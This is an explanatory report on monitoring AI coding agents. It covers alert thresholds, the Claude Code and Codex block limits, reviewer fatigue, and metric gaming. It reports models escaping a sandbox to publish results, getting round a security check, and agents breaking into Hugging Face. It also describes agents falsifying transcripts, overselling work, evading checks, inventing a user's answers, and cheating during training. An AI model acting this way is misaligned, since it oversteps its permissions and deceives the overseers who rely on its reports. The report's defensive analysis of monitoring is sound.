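Suppose a company's AI agents take 20,000 turns a month, and the company sends the longest 1 in 1,000 to a reviewer. Across all turns, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, but these long turns are ten times as likely to be harmful as the average turn.

| | Longest turns | All other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 20 | 19,980 |
| Chance that each is harmful | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
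| Expected harmful turns | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The company would find about 1 per cent of the harmful turns (0.02 ÷ 2), even if the reviewer recognised every harmful turn that triggered an alert. It would find one every 50 months and miss about 99 in that time. If each review takes 15 minutes, the reviewer would spend 250 hours for each harmful turn found.

The calculation is the same for any alert:

share of harmful turns found = share of turns flagged × how many times likelier than average they are to be harmful

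Flagging the longest 1 per cent of turns would find 10 per cent of the harmful ones but would create 200 alerts a month. The 10 per cent figure is optimistic, because the other 180 turns are shorter than the longest 20 and may be less risky.

An alert on consequential actions that nobody approved could work much better. If 100 turns a month contained such an action, including one of the two harmful turns, reviewers would catch half the harmful turns and spend 25 hours per harmful turn found. These figures are invented, but this kind of alert has a general advantage because it is triggered by actions that can do damage.

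Length alerts remain useful for finding agents that are stuck in a loop or running up large bills.

### Claude Code's 3-and-20 rule

If the reviewer model in auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total builds up throughout the session until it triggers a pause. Anthropic introduced the rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want. Users cannot change either limit.

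In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block an average of 20 actions in a session where it reviewed 5,000 harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that false blocks alone will reach a threshold on total blocks rises steeply with session length.

| Harmless actions reviewed | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least 20 |
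|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | Almost zero |
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 7,500 | 30 | 98% |

The fixed total therefore becomes stricter as a session lengthens. Twenty blocks in 500 reviewed actions is a rate of 4 per cent, ten times the normal rate of false blocks, while 20 in 10,000 is half the normal rate. Few sessions are likely to reach those lengths, because reading files and editing the project do not count as reviewed actions.

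Three false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million attempts if the errors were independent, but they probably are not. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. If the reviewer has no record that a server belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to use that server. Suppose one reviewed action in 250 is falsely blocked for this reason, and each of the next two attempts has an even chance of being blocked. Auto mode would then pause about once per 1,000 reviewed actions.

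The rule may also act too late. In March, the reviewer caught 83 per cent of real overreaching actions. If an agent made three such attempts and each had that chance of being caught, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one got through:

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 per cent

The pause depends on the user's attention, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. Someone who approves by habit could end the pause with one click.

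Unattended runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached the limit. As of September 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, it refuses the blocked action but lets the agent continue. A company that wants repeated blocks to stop an overnight run must therefore add its own control, such as a program that monitors the log and ends the session.

### Codex's rolling window

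Codex also stops after three refusals in a row. Its second limit, according to OpenAI, is ten refusals in the last 50 reviews of the same turn, rather than a fixed total. When Codex reaches either limit, it shows a warning and ends the turn.

In OpenAI's snapshot of internal use, the reviewer refused seven of 720 requests, or about half a refusal per 50 reviews. The limit of ten refusals in 50 reviews would be roughly 20 times that rate. Because old refusals drop out of the window, an agent refused at the usual rate can work all day without reaching the limit.

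| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive limit | 3 blocks | 3 refusals |
| Other limit | 20 blocks in total | 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews |
| Period covered | Session | Turn |
| Response | Ask the user | End the turn |

The rolling window has the opposite weakness to Claude Code's total. An agent could have nine refusals in every 50 reviews and carry on indefinitely if it never had three in a row. After 1,000 reviews it would have 180 refusals, whereas Claude Code would have paused it at 20.

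A company that builds its own agents could combine a rolling window with a limit on total blocks that rises with the number of reviews. If the normal false-block rate is 0.4 per cent and the limit is three standard deviations above the expected total, the agent would pause at seven blocks after 500 reviews and at 34 after 5,000. This limit would be stricter than Claude Code's limit on total blocks in short sessions and more lenient in long ones.

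### How many alerts reviewers can handle

If a security team has ten hours a week for alerts and needs 20 minutes to read a transcript properly, it can handle 30 alerts a week. If the thresholds produce 90, the team will leave 60 unread or skim all 90. The company can hire more reviewers or drop the alerts that rarely reveal a problem, starting with those about actions that are easy to undo.

Automatic review can greatly reduce the number of questions that reach a person. Under manual approval, all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would have interrupted the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused seven requests, and that the agent then found a safer approach in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

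Turan's paper uses a computer simulation to examine what happens when reviewers get more requests than they can handle. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. An AI model scores the 125 actions for risk, and the system sends those above a chosen score to the reviewer.

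| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. When Turan instead assumed a reviewer who never tired, and weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy was to send nearly everything. A company that ignores fatigue could therefore set its alert thresholds much too low.

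A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them dangerous and scattered at random, and the reviewer has Turan's capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100, they will catch 2.8 of the five on average. If a filter passes on only 40 requests, including four of the dangerous ones, they will catch 3.8. But if the filter keeps only two of the dangerous ones, the reviewer will catch fewer than two, so sending fewer requests helps only if the filter keeps enough of the dangerous ones.

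An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the model, when the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When the system sent 26 per cent, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

The benefit of sending fewer requests follows from Turan's assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas the testers in Anthropic's seeded experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Their catch rate was even lower later on, which supports a decline but not the model's particular numbers. A company should use its own seeded tests to measure how many requests its staff can handle.

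### When developers want to be asked

Fatigue also depends on whether people think the questions are worth answering. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through code review. The sample is small, but these answers suggest that a system that asks about every command would not suit most of these users.

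Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask. It first applies hard constraints, such as a ban on editing the settings of a live system. A statistical model then scores each remaining action from features such as the size of the change and how often the developer refused similar ones. In the demonstration, the scores led to three responses:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Go ahead without comment |
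| 0.20 to 0.90 | Go ahead, but flag the action for inspection after the run |
| Below 0.20 | Stop and ask the developer |

The middle band gives reviewers something to examine without interrupting anyone. It suits only reversible actions, because reviewers inspect them after they have run.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total, using invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. Another AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's preferences in its instructions, asked about two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The researchers ran each test once and have not yet studied real users.

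A system that learns from approvals may also learn from careless ones. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins if they have approved at least 90 per cent of past decisions. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, so a typical user could meet that threshold without reading them. Hedwig also does not yet consider whether a change can be undone. Organisations that adopt this approach should not let the system learn to skip check-ins for hard-to-undo actions, and should use seeded tests to check that users read what they approve.

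### What an alert should trigger

The response to an alert should match the strength of the evidence, because most alerts will be false alarms. Four responses, from mildest to strongest, cover most cases.

| Response | When to use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of transcripts | A weekly rate leaves its limits | Reviewers' time |
| Ask the user | The transcript does not explain what happened | The user's time |
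| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent or a broad allow-rule went too far | More prompts and some blocked work |
| Pause the agent | Damage may be under way, or the agent keeps trying to get around a block | Unfinished work |

Reviewers read the transcript first because this takes little effort and is usually necessary. OpenAI notes that ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but not why. The user may also know something that isn't in the transcript, such as whether a deleted folder was disposable.

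Suppose interruptions jump to 140 in a week and most of the extra ones come from one project. The analyst reads ten transcripts and finds that the agent keeps trying to deploy to a server that has moved. The developers confirm the cause. Until they fix the address, the company makes the agent ask before every deployment. In Claude Code, an administrator can do this with an ask rule for the deploy command and leave auto mode on for everything else.

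A single event can justify a pause even when every rate is normal. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. If an agent did this with access to customers' data, the company should stop it first and investigate afterwards. The person on duty needs the authority to stop the agent without waiting for a manager.

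Pausing an agent can also cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. For agents that work without approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that the system can reach a tested safe state, by measures such as preserving important data and rolling back changes. A company should therefore practise stopping its agents. Where possible, the stop should take effect between actions.

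Each new restriction also needs an end condition, such as ten clean deployments. Without one, prompts will accumulate after every alert, and staff may respond by switching to bypass mode.

### Revising the limits

Reviewers should record whether each alert led to a harmful action, a lesser problem or nothing. Investigators should also trace each real incident back to see whether any alert had flagged it. The results for one quarter might look like this:

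| Alert | Alerts | Useful alerts | Incidents flagged, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest turns | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Consequential actions without approval | 300 | 6 | 3 |
| Interruption rate outside its limits | 4 | 1 | 0 |

None of the 60 alerts on the longest turns was useful, so the company has good reason to spend less time on those turns, although the true rate of useful alerts could still be as high as about 5 per cent. It should also study the two incidents that triggered no alert. But it should not adjust every limit to fit only five incidents, because the next five may be quite different.

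Updating the baseline automatically can hide slow changes. If people interrupt 2 per cent less often each week, the expected count falls from 100 to 59 in half a year. A baseline that averages the previous four weeks falls too, so each new count will be only about five below it, well within the limits. With a baseline fixed at the start, the expected count would fall below the lower limit of 71 after about 17 weeks.

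A fixed baseline has to be replaced after a known break, such as a new model or a new default permission mode. For the first few months there will be too few weeks of data to calculate new limits, so reviewers can read a random sample of transcripts each week, along with every turn that contains a consequential action.

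## How all three signals can look normal while risk rises

Alert limits can only catch problems that change at least one of the three signals. An organisation may record session length, auto-approval and interventions correctly and set sensible limits, yet still miss a series of harmless-looking steps that adds up to a leak, an overnight job that nobody was there to stop, or a false report that the user believed. People can also change the numbers without reducing the risk, particularly if a manager rewards them for it.

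### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that customers have complained about and then publish the project. The agent reads the complaints, copies a few into a test file and publishes everything to a public repository. It has permission for each step, but together the steps expose customers' data. The log contains a short turn with no blocks or interruptions. The earlier sum for expected harm leaves out this kind of damage.

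OpenAI had a similar problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and published its result there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

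In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security check blocked its first attempt, it got around the check through steps that could each look acceptable. It stated what it was doing in both its messages to the user and its written reasoning, so a person who read the transcript would have found out.

OpenAI doesn't report approval or interruption rates for these runs, but the rates could have been normal. One blocked action is well below the limits at which Codex ends a turn, and an hour of persistence is normal for a model designed to work much longer.

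Because of incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring access, the company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

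OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. However, OpenAI published no counts, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. Some of the misses look minor mainly because of how they ended. The model unnecessarily started another agent in bypass mode, tried and failed to connect to colleagues' machines, and issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop if it had not timed out.

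OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but the finding depends partly on how well the monitor detects circumvention. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor's first version conservative and has been adjusting it to interrupt users less without weakening it. Each adjustment could lower the catch rate, so the replays need repeating.

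Monitoring whole runs can also require far more reading than reviewing single actions. Over a run of 1,000 actions, a monitor that rereads the entire run after every action reads 500,500 action records (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) instead of 1,000. Checking after every 50 actions cuts the total to 10,500, but the agent may do a lot of damage between checks.

Checking a record of changed resources takes less work than reading the run. The organisation logs what each run created, altered, deleted or published, and compares the list with the request. This would reveal a public GitHub submission from a task limited to Slack, for example. The record should come from the systems that changed, because an agent's own log may be incomplete. The record will not include data that the agent only read, or changes on systems that the organisation does not control.

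### Runs that nobody supervises

Suppose a company's staff interrupt 50 of their agents' 1,000 turns a week, and the company then adds 1,000 unattended overnight turns a week. If the dashboard pools all the turns, the interruption rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, although staff supervise the original turns as before. If the dashboard leaves out the overnight turns, the rate stays at 5 per cent, but the chart omits half the agents' work. Neither figure measures the risk of the overnight work. The approval rate doesn't measure it either, because it can't be calculated for a run with no approval prompts.

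In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability in an environment it intended to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

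METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 made up at most about 6 per cent, and an average across all the runs could easily have hidden them.

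The test ran automatically and without Auto-review, so it would have produced no human approvals to count, and zero interruptions would have been normal. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes other warnings, and the table lists the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
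| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
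| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came six days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. That match and other traces Hugging Face had found connected the two investigations.

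Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue, so more alerts alone would not have solved the problem. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

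Run length was somewhat informative, because the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to join the message board. The kind of task also mattered a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A company that runs agents unattended could therefore watch for agents that keep working after repeated failures, and end runs that cannot succeed.

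OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its research. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI was assessing its own monitor against a known attack, after using hindsight to improve its methods.

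### The cost of investigating whole runs

METR's investigation gives an idea of what it costs to read transcripts thoroughly. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models. For about 1,300 transcripts, the credits alone came to roughly $300 each, although some of the money went on experiments and most companies' transcripts would be much shorter.

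Even at that price, the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, describing the AI analysis as "often missing key details, wrong" and reports that he found it hard to understand. Fortune takes this as a reason to doubt the monitoring that OpenAI plans to rely on. But reconstructing what hundreds of agents did together is harder than flagging one suspicious run, and a monitor can raise a useful alarm without explaining the whole incident.

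The records themselves may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims, so the difference remains unexplained. An organisation can guard against falsified records by keeping a second record that agents cannot alter, such as network logs stored elsewhere.

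METR took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI defined the period METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. A full independent investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

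Continuous monitoring has a different problem, which is that most of its alerts can be false. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor able to detect a problem in one run may not raise useful alerts across millions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless runs. A million runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which would take about 333 hours to check at 20 minutes each. If there were also ten harmful runs and the monitor caught them all, only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be real.

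Incident reports from outside the organisation can reveal problems that internal monitoring misses, and receiving them takes little effort. But they arrive after the damage is done, and only if a victim notices it and decides to report it. Legal reporting requirements may not solve this problem. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

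### Failures that users do not notice

People cannot push back on a mistake they have not seen. Baumann and colleagues report that users typically catch agents' errors only when they inspect the output, and that agents rarely signal uncertainty.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 30 of 100 turns and users notice 24 of the mistakes. If they push back whenever they notice one, the pushback rate is 24 per cent. A new model then makes mistakes in 40 turns but writes more convincing summaries, so users notice only 16. The pushback rate falls to 16 per cent, while the number of unnoticed mistakes rises from 6 to 24. A manager who saw only the pushback rate would think the new model was better.

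*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, estimates how often agents give such misleading reports. Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. It looked for overselling, in which the agent's messages make the work seem more complete, successful or thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. It also looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

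A Claude model judged each transcript against detailed written criteria, which the researchers had revised after trying them on 100 sessions. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live system. During development, the researchers had an OpenAI model argue against each severe finding and used the disagreements to improve the criteria.

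| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The 34.7 per cent figure includes claims that something worked when the agent had not checked, even if it did work, and claims that the agent later corrected, so it is not the share of sessions in which agents lied. Transluce compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts but gives no error rate. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used one model, Opus 4.6, so newer models may behave differently.

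One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion (41). Without those cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1 per cent. Transluce suggests that this user's detailed review rules gave the agent more rules to break. A careful user can therefore have a worse-looking record than someone who asks for no checks.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned product. The question tool failed and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them as decisions and presented a summary. The user asked why no questions had appeared and where the answers came from. The 16 failed questions could have been counted as agent-initiated stops to consult the user, which would make this agent look unusually careful.

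Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found 25 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In each of these, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. These runs would look complete in a log that recorded only whether each run ended with an answer.

Most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined in detail contained evidence of the mistake, but no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The researchers judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have found the problem in 74 per cent of the 95 runs. They did not rerun the tasks with such a reviewer, so this is an estimate, not a measured catch rate.

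A company can easily check some of an agent's claims by using software to compare them with the log. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the software can look for the test command and its result. This works for specific claims but not for vague ones such as "everything is ready". It also does not show whether the tests covered the right things. Transluce found omissions especially hard to catch, because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something that was not there.

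Independent sampling covers more kinds of failure. At Transluce's SWE-chat rates, a reviewer who reads eight random sessions has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of overselling. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a severe case, the reviewer would need to read about 165 sessions, which would take more than 80 hours at half an hour each. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every case. A transcript shows only part of the project, so reviewers sometimes need to run the code or inspect the affected system.

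### When a signal becomes a target

If a manager offers a team a bonus for cutting interruptions from 100 to 50 a week, the team can reach that target in several ways.

| What the team does | Effect on risk |
|---|---|
| Writes clearer requests | Falls |
| Stops interrupting slow but harmless runs | Little change |
| Lets the agent finish and repairs the work by hand | Rises if some actions cannot be undone |
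| Moves work to unattended runs | Rises |
| Stops watching | Rises |

All five reduce the count, so the manager cannot tell from the target which one happened. The last three also take less effort than improving every request.

A target for fewer permission prompts has the same flaw. According to Trębacz and colleagues, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Full access removes the remaining stops, so it scores slightly better even though it is riskier. Some frustrated users already choose it to avoid prompts, and a bonus for meeting the target would give others a reason to do the same.

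Rewarding refusals creates a different problem. Suppose a team answers 1,000 prompts a week, five of them dangerous, and normally refuses 30, including one of the dangerous ones. The manager sets a target of 100 refusals. If staff choose the extra 70 at random from the prompts they would have approved, they will catch 0.3 more dangerous requests on average:

70 × 4 ÷ 970 ≈ 0.3

The refusal rate more than triples, but the team still approves most of the dangerous requests and blocks about 70 more harmless ones. Staff who want to protect their work may refuse only trivial actions that the agent can easily repeat, which catches no more of the dangerous requests. If the target is a rate of 10 per cent, they can also add allow-rules for harmless commands, leaving fewer requests to review, until 30 refusals are enough to meet it.

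These team examples are hypothetical, but OpenAI has documented agents that learned to cheat during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the reward it received reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. A company that trains an agent to be interrupted less often faces a similar risk, because the agent could succeed by making its mistakes harder to notice instead of making fewer of them.

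A company that must set a target can pair it with a measure that gets worse when people cheat. It could pair a target for fewer interruptions with the number of serious faults that independent reviewers find in a random sample of finished work. It could pair a target for refusals with the catch rate in seeded tests and the share of harmless requests that staff refuse. The reviewers should not share the team's bonus, and they should choose the sample themselves and include unattended runs. These checks take staff time every month. A small sample will still miss rare but serious harm, so the company also needs a record of changes to its most important systems.
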